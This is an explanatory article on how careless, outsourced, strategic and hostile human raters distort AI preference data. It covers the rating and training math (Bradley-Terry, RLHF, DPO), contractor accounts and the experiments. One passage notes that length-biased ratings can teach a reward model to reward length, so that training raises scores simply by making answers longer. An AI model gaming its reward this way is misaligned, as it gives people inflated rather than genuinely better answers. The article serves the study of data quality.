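# Strategic and Insincere Human Feedback in AI Preference Data

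## How human ratings train and rank AI models

Developers of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, depend on people to judge which outputs are good. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and records which one is better. Collections of these records are called preference data. Developers train models on this data, and both developers and the public use it to choose between finished models. Both uses work only to the extent that people report what they really prefer. But paid raters sometimes click at random or let a chatbot answer for them, and voters on public leaderboards sometimes vote to promote a favourite model.

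A *rater* is anyone whose judgement of AI outputs is recorded, whether a paid contractor, a survey participant or a user who votes. A *comparison* is one recorded choice between two answers to the same prompt. Asking raters for comparisons became standard because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves. AI systems now do some of this judging too, though Lambert says their share is unknown for the latest models.

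### One comparison and its two uses

Suppose the prompt is a question about how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and both answers are correct. Answer A has five sentences: blot the stain, rinse with cold water, dab on wool detergent, test the detergent on an inside seam first, and keep hot water away because it shrinks wool. Answer B has two: blot the stain, then soak the jumper in cold water with wool detergent.

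Rating formats vary by developer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors after a screening test and had them rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Other developers have raters compare two answers on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-step scale but, according to Lambert, recorded only A or B for training.

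Members of the public do similar work on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where a visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes with one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as "A is better," "B is better," "tie," and "both are bad." The models' names appear only after the vote.

Whatever interface the rater used, the resulting record contains the prompt, the two answers, the choice and often an identifier for the rater, but not the rater's reasons.

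A developer can then train a model on the record, or use it to decide which of several models to release. Arena supports the second use on a large scale. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows a company to test several unreleased variants of a model under codenames. Arena normally collects at least 1,000 votes on each variant and gives the company the results privately. According to Arena's *FAQ*, these votes can influence which models move forward. Training and ranking also overlap. Arena shares conversation data from these tests with the companies, and in the July 30, 2026 entry of its *Product Changelog*, it announced a ranking method that relies on reward models (models that predict what raters will choose) built from millions of votes.

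### From choices to scores

Both uses need a way to get from choices to numbers. The common one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and makes the chance of preferring one answer depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When responses A and B have equal scores, the probability P that A is preferred is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by 1 and 95% if A leads by 3. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so only the differences between scores matter. Solving the formula for the difference gives r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)), the natural logarithm of the odds.

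If 70% of sincere raters prefer A, the careful answer about the jumper, and 30% prefer B, the score difference is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. A developer with enough raters, all of them sincere, would get this figure, so it is the baseline for measuring any distortion.

A *reward model* learns such scores for answers that no rater has seen. Developers take a language model, remove the layer that produces words and put in its place one that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. They then adjust the network until the following quantity, the loss, is as small as possible on average over all comparisons:

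loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

When 70% of raters pick A over B, a reward model that scores A 0.85 above B has an average loss of 0.61, with a loss of 0.36 each time a rater picks A and 1.20 each time a rater picks B. If the score difference rises to 2, the average loss rises to 0.73 because the model now overestimates how often raters pick A. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of raters who chose A, so fitting the model reproduces the split in the data regardless of who produced it.

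In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. A penalty, whose strength developers set with a number β, grows as the language model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. This keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tried the approach on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and Ouyang and colleagues applied it to the language model GPT-3. Raters take no part in this stage, which for InstructGPT ran on 31,000 prompts without human labels. Whatever the reward model had learned from the contractors, right or wrong, therefore affected the score of every new answer.

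*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a known result. For any set of scores, the model that best meets the RLHF objective gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging this formula gives the score that a model's own probabilities imply for each answer. That score is β ln(π/π_ref), where π is the answer's probability under the model in training and π_ref its probability under the starting model, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt and cancels when two scores are subtracted. With these implied scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, the loss above becomes a loss on the language model itself. Developers can then skip both the reward model and the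 reinforcement learning, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) counts as a large reduction in complexity. The raters' split matters just as much as before, and a modest majority among them can become near certainty in the model. To match a lead of 0.85 with β = 0.1, the model has to multiply its odds of writing A rather than B by (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800.

A public leaderboard applies the same formula to whole models instead of single answers. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, fit one score per model, choosing the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. They reweight the votes so that pairs of models shown more often do not count for more. Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, explained in a post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), that it made the change because Elo gives recent games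 more weight. That suits players, who improve, but a fixed model stays the same, so the order of votes should not matter. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

The published scores still resemble chess ratings because Arena multiplies the fitted values by 400 and adds 1,000. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena* uses a base-10 logistic curve to convert differences on this scale into win probabilities. A model that wins 70% of its votes against another therefore scores about 147 points higher, roughly the gap between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-70B-chat in the December 2023 table. Arena now prints the range of ranks that the confidence intervals allow next to each rank. These intervals account for chance variation in which votes came in, but not for votes that don't mean what they seem to.

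### What the formulas assume

RLHF, DPO and the leaderboard all treat a recorded choice as a noisy but sincere report of a preference. Rafailov and colleagues write that preferences are "assumed to be generated by some latent reward model". The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that choices between answers with nearly equal scores could go either way, and that this noise decreases as the gap in scores widens. Christiano and colleagues thought people make some mistakes even on easy pairs, so they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers uniformly at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. Their correction still models only honest mistakes, at a rate they set in advance and applied to every comparison.

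*Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, calls the gap between what people choose and what they prefer the "inversion problem". Its causes include habit, fatigue, context and strategic behaviour. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, argues that preferences themselves drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, and have many dimensions that a reward model reduces to one number. These problems are separate from insincerity, which is a fault in how a preference is reported. A rater whose taste changes between Monday and Friday can still report it faithfully on both days.

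### Sincere and insincere answers

Suppose the record about the jumper shows a vote for B, the short answer. Any row of this table could lie behind it.

| Source of the vote | Definition | How the vote for B came about |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere rater | Considers the answers and reports the one they prefer by the criterion asked for | Reads both, finds the extra advice in A needless, picks B |
| Careless rater | Makes a choice that does not depend on the content of the answers | Always clicks the right-hand button, where B happens to be |
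| Outsourced answer | A choice or comment that an AI system produces and a rater submits as their own | Pastes both answers into a chatbot, which picks B |
| Strategic rater | Misreports a real preference in order to move the trained model or ranking towards it | Thinks A slightly better here, but wants future models to be brief and expects other raters to reward length, so picks B |
| Hostile rater | Answers so as to make the model or ranking worse, or to serve an outside aim | Sees that A is better and picks B to spoil the data, or because the company behind B is paying |

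Strategic and hostile raters both misreport, but with different aims. A strategic rater wants the model to be trained well, but toward their own taste. On a graded scale, they may only exaggerate, answering "much better" when they think "slightly better". Outsourcing describes an answer more than a rater, because the same contractor may read the morning's comparisons and give the afternoon's to a chatbot. The *sincere share*, s, is therefore the fraction of raters who are sincere or, where stated, the fraction of answers that are.

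A sincere rating can still reflect poor judgement. A rater who skims A, misses the warning about hot water and chooses B makes an honest error if a second reading would have led them to choose A. A rater who reads the warning and still prefers B makes no error, because people differ about how much advice they want on treating a stain. The 30% who prefer B honestly disagree with the 70% who prefer A.

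Raters often disagree even when they are all honest. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between raters who understand the task the same way and try to be consistent. Ouyang and colleagues found that the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. On the jumper pair, two random sincere raters would agree in only 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²).

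Chiang and colleagues tried to distinguish disagreement from error by having graduate students judge a random sample of 160 Arena comparisons again. The students could check facts with a search engine and had three to five minutes for each comparison. Every comparison included GPT-4-Turbo. The students agreed with each other 90% of the time when the other model was the weaker Llama-2-13B and 79% of the time when it was GPT-3.5-Turbo. Their agreement with the public's votes ranged from 73% to 83%. Chiang and colleagues attribute the disagreement between students mostly to prompts without a right answer, and most of the remaining disagreement with the public to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. That may well be right, but agreement rates cannot distinguish this explanation from careless voting, which would leave the same kind of gap.

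A single record is even weaker evidence of whether a rater is sincere. Suppose 80 of 100 raters are sincere and the other 20 are careless and choose at random. On the jumper pair, 24 of the sincere raters (30%) and 10 of the careless ones vote for B. The probability that a rater is sincere starts at 80% and changes only a little after one vote, falling to 71% (24/34) if the vote is for B and rising to 85% (56/66) if it is for A. A developer who discarded the votes for B as suspect would lose 24 sincere opinions to remove 10 random ones, and would still miss a chatbot whose choices match the majority's, because it would vote for A.

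## Documented cases of careless, outsourced and strategic rating

It is hard to tell from a single vote whether the rater was sincere, so most evidence of insincere rating comes from outside the preference data, in contractors' accounts to journalists and experiments on related tasks. The cases journalists have reported mostly involve outsourced answers.

### Contractors for OpenAI and Google

On September 22, 2026, the news site 404 Media published *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an investigation into the contractors who rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. It drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. According to one document, a project can involve more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three said that people had lost their work for using AI, and one said that "in a group of thousands there are tons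 that have been caught." Another, who admitted using AI, shared what they presented as a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

The projects also employ contractors to review other contractors' work and catch AI use. Their written instructions forbid AI detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable, and AI itself, including the grammar checker Grammarly. Reviewers instead look for repetitive words, heavy use of em dashes and very quick work. They are not allowed to tell suspected contractors what raised suspicion, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

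Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data for AI developers. A Mercor spokesperson told Cox, without giving figures, that its contracts "strictly prohibit" using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in the report, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

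The rules, the letter and Mercor's reply together leave little doubt that some contractors hand in AI-generated work. The evidence on how many do so is much weaker because it is only one anonymous person's impression. It is also unclear whether the people who lost their work had used AI to choose between answers or only to write their comments.

A fourth contractor, who has trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or deliberately pick the worst output. The same person is therefore careless on some comparisons and hostile on others, where they have to work out which output is worst. The contractor wasn't sure it made much difference, with hundreds of other people rating too, but added, as quoted by IBTimes Australia, "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse." Nobody has checked this account against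 the person's ratings, but it is a first-hand admission and the only one in this reporting that describes deliberate sabotage.

HuffPost Greece summarises similar accounts of outsourcing that workers gave to the magazine New Scientist. A worker under the pseudonym Alice called the practice very widespread. She said that every company she had worked for had clear rules against it, but that only the most careless people get caught, because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. Another worker, "Bob", broke the rules himself before he was promoted to a job catching others. His employer's monitoring tool took screenshots at random moments, and some showed ChatGPT open in another tab. If Alice is right, there is more outsourcing than the number of dismissals suggests, though how much more is unknown.

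An earlier case involves "Bulba Experts", a programme run by the data-labelling company Scale AI in which specialists were supposed to train Google's AI systems. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises the magazine Inc.'s reporting on internal Scale documents, which it obtained in 2025, just after Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with spam, which the documents define as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes." A former manager said that nobody verified contributors' degrees, and that Scale once moved 800 spammers into the manager's team. Many spammers still got paid, and some of those Scale caught came back by using a VPN to hide their location. Supervisors were advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, a detector of AI-generated text of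 the kind that OpenAI's reviewers are now forbidden to use.

A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers." The spokesperson was disputing how much spam reached Google more than whether Scale received any. Inc.'s evidence is stronger than an interview alone because it includes Scale's own documents, but Landymore reports it second-hand, and the spam it describes is mostly written work. The evidence shows more about how poorly a large supplier could supervise its workers than about how people choose between two answers.

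### Why raters cut corners

Payment per task rewards speed over care unless somebody notices the difference in quality. Suppose a platform pays $2 for a comparison and allows eight minutes for it, or $15 an hour. A rater who clicks after two minutes makes $60 an hour. One who takes ten minutes to check the facts in both answers makes $12 an hour, or nothing if the platform refuses to pay for overruns.

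In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a freelance communications expert called Victoria describes a project for a leading AI lab on which the client drastically cut the time allowed per task. Workers who ran over went unpaid for those tasks. The project's workforce also tripled, so more people were competing for the same work.

The $15 figure is the median hourly wage in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. More than half of the workers who get time estimates for their tasks said the estimates are often too short to do the work accurately. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly receive tasks they aren't adequately trained for. About two-thirds spend at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% are paid for that time. Someone who has waited unpaid for hours has good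 reason to get through as many tasks as possible before they run out. AWU-CWA is a union and TechEquity an advocacy group, and 160 people cannot represent the whole workforce, but accounts from elsewhere are similar. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that Scale's platform Outlier pays less than the minimum wage in several countries and may pay nothing for the first stage of a project.

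The work is also insecure. TPI's *Dietro le quinte dell’intelligenza artificiale* reports that GlobalLogic, a company whose staff train Google's Gemini models, dismissed more than 200 workers after they protested about their pay and conditions. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on people who train AI, describes a writer under the pseudonym Katya whose Mercor project stopped without warning after she had worked on it for two days. Mercor then offered her a project evaluating chatbot conversations, with 45 minutes' notice of the introductory call on a Sunday evening. She accepted because she was afraid of losing work again, and worked until she had to sleep. A rater near the end of such a shift may stop reading before clicking, without intending to cheat anyone.

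According to HuffPost Greece's summary, Alice blames the companies and argues that if they want quality data, they should offer quality contracts instead of low pay for short projects that end without notice. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Katya's income was just as insecure and she said she enjoyed the work and found it well paid. Some of the OpenAI work reportedly pays over $50 an hour, and the contractor with the termination letter complained of joyless work, not low pay. None of these sources compares the quality of ratings under different wages or deadlines.

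Strict checking can push people towards AI. "Carol", another of New Scientist's interviewees, first used a chatbot to make sure her work followed the project's guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income. After that, she said, it became easier to put everything through a chatbot. Even using AI only to check one's work can change the data. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators labelled texts, some of them with an AI system's suggestions on the screen. The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster, and the overall distribution of labels moved towards the AI's own. A rater who reads both answers and then asks a chatbot for a second opinion may therefore submit something between a sincere and an outsourced rating.

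Raters who believe they are training AI to replace people's jobs have a reason to want worse models, which could motivate hostile rating. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 52% of workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. The survey does not establish that any of them act on this motive. The contractor who picked the worst outputs mentioned having felt guilty about doing this kind of work but did not explain why.

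### Experiments on deliberate steering

None of these workers describes misreporting a preference to get a model they would like better. The evidence for strategic rating comes from experiments in which researchers changed what people believed about how their data would be used.

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so rejecting an unfair offer costs that player money. Participants judged proposals from other people or from an AI, and the researchers told some of them that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. The study had five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people and payouts of $1 to $6, according to Washington University in St. Louis'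 *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

People who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even at a cost to themselves. They did this whether or not they could benefit from the AI later. When they returned for a second session and learned that their choices would no longer train anything, they kept behaving the same way. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. If the same thing happened with preference data, a developer could not restore a rater's ordinary judgement simply by telling them the training was over.

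It is less certain that these people were acting strategically. The researchers did not ask them about their motives, and Kool told Washington University in St. Louis that the training instruction may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. "They may not really be thinking about the future consequences," he said.

Treiman, Ho and Kool tested that possibility in three follow-up experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025). They told some participants that they were training an AI to respond to proposals that they or others would make in a later session. A selfish player would do best by accepting unfair offers, which would bring in money immediately and teach the AI to accept unfair offers that the player could exploit later. Participants rejected the unfair offers anyway. The researchers take this as a sign that people rely more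 on intuition than on calculation when they train AI. The result counts against the idea that raters work out how each answer will change the model, but it supports the simpler claim that people choose differently when they know an AI will learn from them.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, studied a setting where personal gain is more obvious. They built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results. Each person listened to music for two five-minute sessions. The researchers told half of them that the system would learn their taste and recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that it would learn what the general population likes.

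Before the second session, the researchers also told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long people listened to each song. A third group received no such information. The player actually picked songs at random throughout, so differences in the songs could not explain differences between the groups.

Participants who thought the algorithm tracked their likes and dislikes liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it tracked their listening time. With first-session behaviour taken into account, the first group gave an average of 2.9 more likes and dislikes per person than the group given no information, and the second group gave 3.0 fewer. Expecting personal recommendations added 3.6 likes and dislikes and 3.0 skips within the first five seconds of a song.

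One objection is that people were just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. That could explain part of the increase in likes, since the instructions mentioned likes, but it less easily explains why the listening-time group used the buttons less, because nobody had mentioned the buttons to them. Another result fits less well with strategic behaviour. People who expect recommendations have more to gain from knowing how the algorithm works, so the information should have affected them more, but Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of this and call the result surprising.

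A listener who likes ten songs and presses "like" for all ten, instead of the usual five, is giving more information, all of it true, so pressing "like" more often is also not the same as lying. The closest evidence of misreporting comes from the survey after the experiment. Nearly half of the participants said they try to steer recommendations on real platforms, and some said they ignore content they like so that they won't see too much of it. That matches the definition of a strategic rater, although participants were describing their own habits from memory.

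These effect sizes cannot be applied to comparisons of chatbot answers. A rater choosing between A and B cannot vote more often to signal a preference, but could exaggerate on a graded scale. Listeners also expected personal recommendations, whereas a rater usually shares the trained model with millions of users and has little influence on it. The ultimatum experiments suggest that people may change their choices even when they don't benefit personally. The main lesson for preference data is that people's choices can depend on how they think those choices will be used. Paid raters normally know that they are training AI, so a developer cannot compare their choices with how the same people ordinarily behave.

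### Measured rates

The best available figures on AI use cover writing by crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text. It also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, said they used such models for open-ended questions. Such self-reports leave out anyone who used AI but did not admit it.

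Velutharambath and colleagues then surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. That count includes anyone who noticed even one, so it doesn't measure how common such answers were. The share rose to 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience. Velutharambath and colleagues think this suggests that others had missed AI use or had not looked for it, though experienced researchers may also have run more studies and so had more chances to find it. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

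Rates of AI use measured on writing tasks may overstate or understate AI use in comparison tasks. Clicking A or B takes much less effort than writing a paragraph, so a rater saves less effort by asking a chatbot. But an outsourced click is harder to catch. Among the researchers who had noticed AI use, the most commonly mentioned signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion. A click has no writing style, and a rater who copies a chatbot's choices can avoid the second sign by working slowly.

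Few studies directly measure careless, outsourced or strategic rating in preference comparisons. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) tests a way to detect unreliable labellers on a dataset of preferences between AI answers, but it simulates the mixed crowd of labellers, so the results don't show how common unreliable labelling is among real raters. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 US crowd workers labelled texts on a site with copying and pasting disabled. They agreed with the study's other human annotators less than AI models did. Carelessness or a lack of training could explain that. The result also suggests that a label outsourced to an AI model may sometimes be more accurate than the worker's own, though such a label is little help to a developer who wants to know what people prefer.

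Raters' explanations of their choices may not show whether they considered the answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people on Prolific compare pairs of chatbot answers and justify each choice. On four trials per person, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to detect 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant, who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the swapped-in answer as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors.

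Wu attributes this to choice blindness, a known failure to notice that one's choice has been switched. People who clicked at random would also miss the switch, but some justifications fitted the original answer instead of the one on the screen, so at least some of the people who reported nothing had read what they chose. The page also showed only one answer, without its A or B label, which made the swap harder to spot. The 91% is therefore not a rate of careless rating. The experiment was small and had a single author, but it shows that a rater's fluent explanation of a choice is poor evidence that the rater made that choice.

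The cases show that careless, outsourced and hostile rating happens in paid work, but not how often. In a group of 5,000 contractors, "tons" of people caught using AI could mean 50 or 1,000, which is 1% or 20%, and neither figure includes those who were never caught. Even a reliable count of people would not show how many of each person's answers were insincere. The 80% sincere share in the jumper example is therefore an assumption chosen for the arithmetic, and the share in a real project could be much higher or lower.

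## How careless and hostile answers change what a model learns

A developer can calculate what any given sincere share would do to the scores. Let p be the proportion of sincere raters who prefer answer A, and q the proportion of insincere raters who choose it. If a fraction s of raters are sincere, the proportion of all raters who choose A is

P = s·p + (1 − s)·q

On the jumper pair, s = 0.8 and p = 0.7, so the sincere raters contribute 0.56 to P, and the other 20% can add between 0 and 0.20. A reward model that fits the data reproduces P, so the learned score difference is ln(P/(1 − P)). The table's last column gives the factor by which DPO with β = 0.1 multiplies the model's odds of writing A rather than B.

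| Behaviour of the other 20% | q | Share choosing A | Score difference | DPO odds factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate sincerely | 70% | 70% | 0.85 | 4,800 |
| Flip coins | 50% | 66% | 0.66 | 760 |
| Report the opposite of their preference | 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 130 |
| Always choose B | 0% | 56% | 0.24 | 11 |

Raters who answer at random move the vote by only four percentage points, but they cut the DPO factor to less than a sixth of its original value. Raters who invert their preferences move the vote twice as far, because each one withholds a sincere answer and also cancels someone else's. Raters who always choose B, whether from hostility or habit, move it the most. A strategic rater has no fixed q, because their choice depends on what they want from the model and how they expect others to vote.

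The developer sees only the vote total. A would also win 62% of comparisons if 40% of raters answered at random and nobody inverted their answers, so the vote on one pair isn't enough to estimate s.

### Random clicking shrinks differences

If the insincere raters flip coins, the formula becomes

P − 0.5 = s·(p − 0.5)

A's lead over an even split falls from 20 points to 16. As long as s is above zero, coin-flipping never reverses the majority on a pair, but it does make the majority harder to detect. With 20% coin-flippers, a developer needs about two-thirds more comparisons to be equally confident that raters prefer A.

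In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), sixty people judged images from DALL-E by estimating the probability that they would prefer one image to another. The researchers removed people who did not follow the instructions, were not native English speakers, or gave probabilities for "X over Y" and "Y over X" that added up to more than 1.1. The 29 people who remained had stronger preferences than the full group, in the same direction on every pair, as one would expect if the people removed had mostly added noise.

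Large score differences shrink by a larger fraction than small ones. The jumper pair keeps 78% of its difference, while a pair on which 95% of sincere raters agree keeps only 62%, falling from 2.94 to 1.82. With 20% coin-flippers, no answer can win more than 90% of comparisons, so no pair can show a difference above 2.20. The reward model therefore underestimates how bad the worst answers are. A developer can't recover the original trained model just by lowering β, because the RLHF objective depends only on r/β, so lowering β would correct the shrinkage only if every difference had shrunk by the same factor.

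Uneven shrinkage can reverse the order of two answers that nobody compared directly. Suppose answer A beats answer D by 2.1, while answer B beats answer C by 1.0 and C beats D by 1.0. A should rank above B, since B leads D by only 2.0 in total. But the gap of 2.1 shrinks to 1.47, while the two gaps of 1.0 shrink to about 0.78 each, or 1.55 in total, so B ranks above A. This matters for leaderboards and reward models because they infer most of their comparisons.

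Insincere raters whose answers aren't random can also reverse a direct comparison. Inverters reverse every pair once they outnumber the sincere raters. Raters who always choose B can reverse some pairs with far smaller numbers. If they make up 20% of all raters, B wins every pair on which fewer than 62.5% of sincere raters prefer A.

### Carelessness that favours some answers

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) simulates tired or inattentive raters on a graded scale by replacing their labels with uniform random draws, which assumes that carelessness does not depend on the prompt or the answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that noise in preference data does depend on the prompt, with complex or ambiguous prompts drawing more disagreement. Some of that disagreement is surely honest, but raters plausibly also skim more when the answers are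 long and technical.

Carelessness on only some prompts can change which model wins. Suppose half of a developer's prompts are casual and half technical. Sincere raters prefer model X on 65% of the casual comparisons and model Y on 70% of the technical ones, so Y wins 52.5% overall. If 20% of the answers are coin flips spread evenly over all prompts, Y still wins 52%. If the same number of coin flips all fall on technical prompts, Y's share there drops from 70% to 62%, and its overall share to 48.5%. The preferred model on each prompt is still the same, but the developer would now release X. Reinforcement learning with these data would also push the model less firmly towards good answers on technical prompts than on casual ones.

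Raters who follow a habit can do more harm than raters who click at random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tendency for longer answers to look more helpful as a common source of error in preference data. If 20% of raters simply choose the longer answer, A wins 76% of the jumper comparisons instead of 70%, and the score difference rises to 1.15, which only exaggerates a real preference. But on another pair, where 60% of sincere raters prefer the shorter answer, the longer one wins 52% of comparisons and the order reverses. At this rate of habitual choice, a longer answer wins if more than 37.5% of sincere raters prefer it.

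Collecting more data makes this error look more certain. With 100 comparisons, the 52% has a margin of error of about ten points, and a developer would treat the pair as undecided. With 100,000, the margin is 0.3 points, and the false majority looks conclusive. The same habit affects the ratings on every prompt, so the reward model can learn to reward length itself, and reinforcement learning can then raise the score simply by making answers longer. Removing careless raters would not fully solve this, since sincere raters can also mistake length for quality.

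Some raters pick the same button whatever the question. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a dataset about online shoppers' intentions, excluded five workers who had each chosen one of four options 65% to 73% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign of low engagement, although an honest rater could produce the same pattern if one option is usually right. In preference comparisons, developers can make this habit much less harmful by randomising which answer appears on which side. Someone who always clicks on the right then chooses each answer about half the time, as if flipping a coin. Randomising doesn't help with raters who choose by length, because an answer stays long wherever it appears.

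### Raters without a preference to report

The mixture formula assumes that every sincere rater has a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question that assumption for much of the data used in RLHF. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have no stable opinion but answered anyway.

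Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of ratings, ranging from those that give no signal about the rater's values to those that give a strong one. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies during conversations. In each example, one person gave different scores to the same reply to the same message.

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Example | Suggested treatment |
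|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | A standard reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task or does not read | A reply that merely repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
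| Genuine preference | The rater holds a real view, perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Careless rating overlaps most clearly with measurement artifacts. A conscientious rater who has no preference between two polite greetings but must pick one can also record a non-attitude. That choice affects the data in the same way as a coin flip, so a project can produce shrunken scores even when all its raters are sincere.

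The second dataset is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States scored 150 prompts from 0 to 100 according to how harmful a helpful answer would be. Unlike in the jumper example, raters in these two datasets did not choose between two answers, so Ghafouri and colleagues' figures cannot be put directly into the mixture formula.

Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found this in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). But in a robustness check on PRISM at the same similarity threshold, they counted 43,933 pairs and found 55% of them inconsistent, and the paper does not explain why the counts differ. The PluriHarms figure includes pairs whose scores ought to differ, since 392 of the 673 observations involve prompts that the researchers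 themselves judged unequal in harm.

A stricter analysis of PluriHarms included only prompts that made the same request in different words. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these cases. One person scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. For PRISM, the researchers classified 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical reply at least 15 points apart, and judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. These classifications are the researchers' interpretations and cover only inconsistent answers, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. Some of the differences may also be reasonable, since the same reply to a thank-you could deserve different scores after a helpful conversation and after a useless one.

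### What a consistency filter removes

To find out whether inconsistency affects the overall result, Ghafouri and colleagues needed a measure for each PluriHarms rater. Nobody in that dataset had scored the same prompt twice, so they compared scores within topics. Three AI models sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For every theme in which a rater had scored at least five prompts, they calculated

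inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores

A rater's ratio is near 1 when their scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts, and low when prompts on the same theme get similar scores. Most raters averaged below 1, and the ratios formed a continuous spread with no separate cluster of bad raters.

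According to the abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. The detailed results support smaller effects. The 13.19 points are the gap in mean harm scores between the more consistent half of the raters, who scored higher, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

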